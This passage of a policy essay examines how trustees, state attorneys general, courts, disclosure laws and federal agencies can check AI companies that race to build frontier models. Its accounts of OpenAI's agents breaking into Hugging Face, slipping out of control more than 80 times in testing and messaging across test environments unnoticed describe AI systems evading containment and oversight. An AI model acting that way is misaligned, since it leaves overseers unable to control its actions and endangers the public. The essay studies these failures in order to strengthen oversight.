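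Anthropic can evidently afford a delay of weeks, and probably one of several months. But a pause long enough to drive customers away would leave the company owing money for computers it no longer fully used. It might then have to ask investors for funding, and they could set conditions even if they had no votes.

### If only one company slows down

If the trustees persuaded Anthropic to hold back and nobody overruled them, they would slow only one company. Fried and Reiter expect businesses without guardians to "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that a more cautious company gives up, so they doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do society much good. Kreps makes a similar point about competition from China, asking whether Anthropic and OpenAI will begin to rethink some of their own restrictions if customers can get an open model that answers any question.

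Anthropic has told investors much the same thing. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what others do, but the rest of what Amodei calls "pacing the frontier" must involve the whole industry, and Anthropic will not slow the development of advanced AI on its own. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

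This is a necessity claim about the success of Anthropic's business. But Anthropic could lose its lead without the world becoming more dangerous, unless the company that replaced it was less careful. Anthropic has also accepted at least one delay. About a month after it filed the prospectus, Amodei announced the pause of at least six weeks before training its next model. He could describe the pause as ordinary security work rather than pacing, but it still gave rivals time they could use.

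An invented example shows how much a rival's behaviour matters. Suppose that releasing a new Anthropic model carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that releasing a less careful rival's similar model carries a 3 per cent chance. If Anthropic holds back, and the rival is 80 per cent likely to release its model, the overall risk is 80 per cent of 3 per cent, or 2.4 per cent. A racing leader might conclude that restraint makes things worse, because 2.4 per cent is more than 2 per cent.

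He would have overlooked what the rival would do if Anthropic went ahead. If the rival is still 80 per cent likely to release its model, the world faces both dangers, and the overall risk is about 4.4 per cent. Holding back would cut that nearly in half. Going ahead would be safer only if it reduced the chance of the rival's release from 80 per cent to about 13 per cent or less. That seems unlikely, because a successful product usually encourages competitors, and Amodei has acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the field.

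The result changes if the rival is much more dangerous. If the rival's model carried a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, releasing Anthropic's model would make the world safer as long as it reduced the chance of the rival's release from 80 per cent to below 70 per cent. No one can measure these probabilities precisely, but trustees who heard a necessity claim could still ask for an estimate of each one, and especially for evidence that Anthropic's release would make the rival's less likely.

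A leader could reply that the point of staying ahead is to keep a leading company's influence over safety and regulation, not to stop any particular release. This is a better argument, but it applies mainly to leaving the race altogether, because a company that postpones one model by three months keeps its researchers and most of its influence.

Competition therefore limits what Anthropic can achieve by holding back, but how much depends on the danger. If the company fears a model might escape its control during testing, stopping the test prevents that accident whatever anyone else does. If it fears thieves might steal a model, waiting until security improves also keeps the model from the people racing leaders say they want to beat. Restraint achieves least when a rival is about to offer the same dangerous ability to the same customers. Even then, a few weeks' delay might give hospitals or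 electricity companies time to fix the weaknesses the model would expose.

The trustees would need to know a lot about rivals to tell these cases apart. METR's review concerned Anthropic's models, and the trustees probably learn about other companies largely from people competing with those companies. Kreps worries about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people are convinced that their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions. Trustees who shared the company's belief that it must stay ahead could find a reason to reject even a delay that did it very little harm.

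The trust could avoid some of the disadvantages of acting alone by supporting a promise that Anthropic would slow down if its main competitors did, though it could not make OpenAI or a company in China agree. Anthropic already lists making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law" among the five aims in its Public Benefit Report. The trustees could reasonably ask the directors what the company had done to bring that about, and replace any who had no good answer, at least in the three seats they freely control.

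## What public bodies can and cannot add

Anthropic's trustees have no say over OpenAI or a company in China, and the people affected by the trustees' decisions cannot make them explain those decisions. Courts, regulators and other public bodies can order people to produce documents and answer questions, and can hold every company in their jurisdiction to the same rule. Among public bodies, state attorneys general have put the most pressure on OpenAI, and they first gained authority over it because it began as a charity.

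### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

Voters in Delaware and California elect their state's attorney general, its chief legal officer. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that the nonprofit's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

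A charity's directors may not give up its property or its control of a business for less than fair value, or for a purpose unrelated to the charity's own. An attorney general who thinks they are about to do so can ask a court to stop them. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI’s Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California to go further and make sure that OpenAI's charitable assets went to independent nonprofits.

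The attorneys general could influence the restructuring without winning a case. While they might still sue, investors could not be sure that the new structure would survive, and some had made part of their funding conditional on the change. OpenAI therefore had strong reason to seek a promise not to object, and the two states could set conditions for giving it. Delaware spent about a year on its review. California investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI dropped its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's oversight and confirmed the safety committee's power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

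California can enforce the terms as a contract. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a loss of its power to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Some of the Foundation's directors must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available to do so every quarter.

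California's promise not to object was also conditional on OpenAI having given it accurate information and left out nothing important. If the state later learned that OpenAI had hidden something, it could argue that the promise no longer held. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement because of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026).

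But the right to notice does not include a right to refuse. If the Foundation announced that it was giving up control, California would have three weeks to find a legal ground for stopping it. The states had the most leverage in 2025, when OpenAI needed something from them. They may have leverage again if the company wants to change the terms before it sells shares to the public. They never had this leverage over Anthropic, which did not start as a charity and so had no charitable assets for them to protect.

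California also had some reason not to press OpenAI too hard, because it wanted the company to stay. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs, tax revenue and economic benefit to the state, and Bonta counted the company's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won.

### The states' lawsuits

Attorneys general can also sue under laws that apply to any business. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable, that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these dangers. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product.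 OpenAI said it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

Most of this has little to do with racing, but some of the states also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving AI unless the company can show that such models are aligned with human values. Pachocki has said that this research is how OpenAI stays at the frontier, so such an order would directly test his claim that it is necessary. A court applying consumer law can readily order a company to stop misleading parents about a chatbot, but the states may struggle to get an order covering research models, which have no consumers yet.

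The states' approach has worked before. Their suits against OpenAI followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But a company can settle without any of its leaders having to admit or defend what they did.

California's suit bears more directly on racing. The state served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own policies and continued despite evidence that it could not contain the models. The state blames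 a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's directors did not accuse Altman of haste when they dismissed him in 2023.

In the complaint, the state also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations. But the number apparently came from the company, and the public might never have heard it without an investigator who could demand answers.

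California is suing under its unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements, and its public nuisance law. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safe roads or clean water. Californian judges decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. OpenAI could therefore argue that it has to test models with hacking skills so that defenders are ready before someone worse attacks. It would then have to support this claim with documents and with witnesses the state could cross-examine. No board or trust has publicly tested a claim of necessity so rigorously. The parties may settle before a judge considers this argument.

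The total penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. The unfair competition law sets a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the total could be up to $200,000. If it counted one for each of a million misled customers, the total could be up to $2.5 billion. An order requiring OpenAI to monitor its tests properly could matter more than either penalty.

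Altman would pay neither sum. California has sued the OpenAI Foundation, the commercial company and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants it may name later, but it has not named any leader. Xinhua's report on the eight-state suits names only OpenAI as a defendant. Florida, however, sued Altman along with five OpenAI entities in June (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026)). According to The Innovation Attorney's newsletter *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, Florida's consumer law allows company officers to be held individually liable if they directed deceptive practices or knowingly permitted them. Florida's suit is about ChatGPT's safety for its users, so even a complete victory would not settle whether Altman was right to race.

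California sued only the organisations. The Foundation is a charity whose assets Bonta is supposed to protect, yet any penalty it paid would come out of money meant for charitable work. Altman is one of its directors and owes it duties that the attorney general can enforce. California could have used charity law to pursue him personally, but chose not to in this suit.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

A court cannot begin an inquiry on its own. Someone with a right to sue must bring a claim in time. Musk sued as a donor, claiming that his gifts to OpenAI had created a charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman, who were both named personally as defendants, had breached it and enriched themselves.

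The jury rejected the suit on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the nine jurors found Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

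Altman and Brockman therefore won without any finding that they had behaved well. Time limits on lawsuits are reasonable because memories fade and people should not have to fear being sued forever, but they suit some wrongs better than others. The consequences of an AI company's decision may become clear only several years later.

Musk was also an awkward plaintiff because he runs a competing AI company. OpenAI argued that he had tried to hire away its staff, a defence the jurors did not need to consider. A rival often has the money and motive to sue when nobody else does. But a rival has little reason to challenge the argument that a company must race because its competitors are worse, since it may need that argument itself.

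The trial was more useful for the information it produced than for its judgment. Lawyers put directors and executives under oath and obtained messages that OpenAI had never published. Most of what the public knows about Altman's dismissal comes from that evidence, which also revealed business ties. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, says that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after its agreement with California. The same campaigners report that a committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and that ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look at Altman's dealings. A lawsuit can help other public bodies even when the plaintiff loses, though this one took more than two years and a billionaire's money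 to get that far.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Europe

Legislatures can set duties in advance, which courts usually cannot. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes California's SB 53 as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act followed, and the European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

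| Law | What the largest developers must disclose | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | To the public, a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. To the state, serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from models used internally | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
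| RAISE Act | A similar framework and similar reports, with serious incidents due within 72 hours | New York's attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator overseeing developers | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Mostly to the European Commission: technical documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessments and serious incidents. To the public, a summary of the training data | The Commission, through its AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

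For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, a fine of 3 per cent would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. A $1 million fine would hardly affect the decisions of OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in a single funding round, although the embarrassment of being fined might.

The European law is also the only one of the three that lets a regulator take a model off the market. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. Its enforcement powers are only four months old and apply mainly to models offered to Europeans, so an accident during internal testing in San Francisco could happen before the Commission had much right to intervene.

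California's law, SB 53, also has a gap in its reporting rules. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents did not physically hurt anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue about whether the company had to report the break-in. The first page of Bonta's complaint cites the older laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53.

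Both state laws largely require a company to say how it will manage danger and then to do what it said. Because the company writes its own promises, it has a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. In the older document, OpenAI committed to stop further development when a model reached a critical level of capability, and to work with outside evaluators. In the new one, it makes no commitment to stop and says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. The older document also covers models used inside the company, while the new one mostly covers models it releases. A breach of the new framework can lead to a fine, but if OpenAI follows that framework and breaks a stricter promise in the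 old one, SB 53 gives the state much weaker grounds to act.

According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI wrote to California's governor after the break-in to support adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53. Racing AI leaders often say they would welcome rules that bind everyone, and this request for audits is some evidence that they mean it. OpenAI would give stronger evidence by adopting audits without waiting for the law.

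Negotiation can greatly weaken a state law, as it did in New York. In June 2025 the legislature passed a bill that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

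None of the three laws requires a chief executive to justify racing. A company must explain how dangerous its model is and what it is doing about the danger, but not why it has to build the model now. A regulator could ask for that explanation as part of a risk assessment, along with the company's evidence about its rivals, and compare that evidence with the rivals' own reports. Only a public body that collects reports from several companies could make that comparison.

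### The US executive branch

The federal government has shown that it can stop a model. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days after the department acted. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

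Anthropic's trustees cannot order the company to withdraw a model, and OpenAI's safety committee is not known to have forced a withdrawal. The Commerce Department could keep a model from a company leading the AI race off the market if it were too dangerous to sell, regardless of what the company's staff and investors thought.

But the public cannot tell what standard a model has to meet. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Companies cannot prepare for a standard they do not know, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies alike. If the criteria are secret, outsiders might not be able to tell whether a regulator held back a model because it was unsafe or to punish a firm that had annoyed the president.

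A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic illustrates that worry. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whom an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. The label threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation after finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law.

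The Pentagon had a serious argument. Elected governments have far better standing than a company's founders to decide how an army uses a lawful tool, and a supplier that keeps a veto over military operations claims a good deal of power. But the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Instead, it tried to damage Anthropic's other business, which showed every AI company that caution can lose it business. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed that contract.

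Not all federal agencies serve the president's priorities so directly, and some have ordinary investigative powers. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. Such a demand resembles a subpoena, and the commission can ask a court to enforce it.

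### What public bodies do better

The clearest advantage of public bodies is that they can compel companies to provide testimony and evidence. The 2023 directors could not question OpenAI's executives without alerting Altman, and Anthropic's trustees depend heavily on what the company and its reviewers choose to show them. A court can punish a witness who lies under oath and a company that destroys evidence. These powers do not guarantee full answers. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But California could respond by suing, and a judge can now order OpenAI to hand over more.

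Public bodies also have a better claim to act for the people at risk. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Bonta's office says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Imposing that cost on the public is close to the wrong that a racing leader most probably commits. Millions of Californians elected Bonta, but people in other countries had no vote, and even Delaware's attorney general, who legally represents all of humanity for this purpose, answers only to Delaware voters.

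Staff and investors would also find a public penalty much harder to undo than a board's decision. In 2023 OpenAI's employees reversed the board's removal of Sam Altman in four days by threatening to leave for Microsoft. A board can remove a chief executive only from its own company, so Altman could still have led them there. If a court had barred him from running an AI company, the employees could still have left, but he could not have led them at Microsoft, because the order would have applied wherever he worked.

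No court has come close to making such an order, and judges would want strong proof of wrongdoing before they did. Companies can also try to escape a public penalty by appealing, lobbying for weaker laws or asking a later attorney general for better terms. These routes take months or years and leave more of a public trail than a weekend of telephone calls, so opponents at least have time to respond.

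### Where they are weak

Public officials often know less about AI than the people they are judging. Delaware hired outside lawyers and an investment bank for its review of OpenAI, but the bank could only value the Foundation's shares, not assess the danger of OpenAI's models. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" the experimental model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had kept it for internal research. The mistake is small, but an official trying to prevent another break-in would need to know that the danger arose before any release.

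Some public bodies have technical staff, including the Commission's AI Office and the US government's centre for AI standards. Others can hire experts. California's memorandum lets the attorney general charge the Foundation for experts who review a major transaction, but the clause does not cover paying someone to examine a new model.

Officials can be as secretive as companies. The memorandum entitles California to a copy of the contract that gives OpenAI's safety committee its right of approval, but the public has not seen the contract. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because the law requires companies to disclose so little. An attorney general who relies on private meetings may learn a lot that the public does not.

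Politics is another problem. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general, which *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says gives the issue "a notable partisan cast". Only eight states joined, compared with 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta. An elected official can also win votes by suing a famous company, whatever the merits. But Florida, which has a Republican attorney general, and California, which has a Democratic one, have both sued OpenAI, which would be hard to explain by loyalty to one party.

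Governments also have a stake in the AI race, which can make them too ready to accept a necessity claim. The Pentagon dispute is a warning, because the government wanted fewer restrictions than the company did. State attorneys general have less at stake in national rivalry, but their states compete for jobs and tax revenue.

Finally, public bodies are slow. Delaware took a year to review one restructuring, and Musk's case took longer to reach a verdict. An AI company may release several models in that time. The Commerce Department acted much faster against Anthropic, but the public has seen little of its reasoning. It is hard to make a public process both careful and quick, which is one reason to keep private overseers who are already inside the company.

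### When law supports a private overseer

OpenAI's memorandum is meant to combine the advantages of private and public oversight. The safety committee has regular access to the company and can act before a release, and the attorney general can go to court if OpenAI does not respect the committee's powers. This arrangement works better for some kinds of failure than for others.

The arrangement should work well if the committee orders a delay and Altman releases the model anyway. The memorandum states plainly that the committee can halt a release, so California would have to prove only that OpenAI had ignored the order, not that the model was dangerous. A judge can decide that quickly and without much technical knowledge. Altman would know this beforehand, so he would be unlikely to defy the committee openly.

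The memorandum is much less useful if the committee believes Altman's claim that a rival is about to release something worse, and allows a model it should have stopped. The memorandum lets the committee stop a release but does not require it to. The attorney general could argue that the directors had failed in their duty to the mission, but courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith, so California would have to prove something like deliberate neglect.

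A third possibility is that the committee never learns of the danger. This may have happened before the break-in, when staff noticed agents from separate test environments messaging one another but did not understand what it meant. The attorney general's quarterly meetings with managers would not have helped if the managers did not understand it either. SB 53 may do more, because it requires the largest developers to give staff who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report them. Developers must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. A legal right to regular reports would have served the directors of 2023 considerably better than the dinner conversation and colleague's screenshots they relied on.

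SB 53 also protects those employees from retaliation if they take certain concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR. It would therefore probably not have covered the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October if, as Korbak's account suggests, they were dismissed for what they told METR. Extending the protection to disclosures made to evaluators whom a company has invited in would help both private and public overseers, because both rely on what those evaluators find.

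The memorandum would give the directors only limited help if they dismissed Altman and the staff revolted again. California could insist on notice before the Foundation gave up control, and could sue if investors forced the safety committee to surrender its powers. But no attorney general can make researchers stay. A public statement from Bonta that the directors had acted properly might still influence employees, particularly if he had seen the evidence and described it.

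The agreement can also protect people only while it lasts, and OpenAI and the attorney general can end it by mutual consent, without a vote by the people it is meant to protect. Fried, who thinks OpenAI might ask for changes, told Gioino that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". Because California has sued the Foundation as well as the company, lawyers now advise the Foundation's directors on how to answer the attorney general, who is supposed to support them. The directors may become less frank with him, at least until the case ends.

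Some of these weaknesses come from the terms California agreed to, not from the idea itself. The memorandum could have required the committee to tell the attorney general whenever it approved a model despite a warning from OpenAI's safety staff, and to explain why. It could also have required the committee to publish a short explanation after every delay, including the two Kolter described in court. Neither duty would have forced OpenAI to reveal how to misuse a model.

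A stronger version would give the private and public bodies different jobs. A committee that the public never chose has a better claim to stop a dangerous project than to approve one, so the law could let a company's own overseers impose a pause immediately but require a public body's consent before the company resumed. The public body would need technical staff, a short deadline and a duty to publish its reasons, and companies would need a right of appeal to a court in case it used its power to reward friends or punish critics. Overseers might hesitate to order a pause they could not lift, and a company might hide problems to avoid one, so certain incidents, such as a model's escape onto the internet, would need to trigger a pause automatically. After the break-in, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August without any known outside approval. Under this rule, it would first have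 had to persuade a public body with no stake in the company that it was safe to continue.
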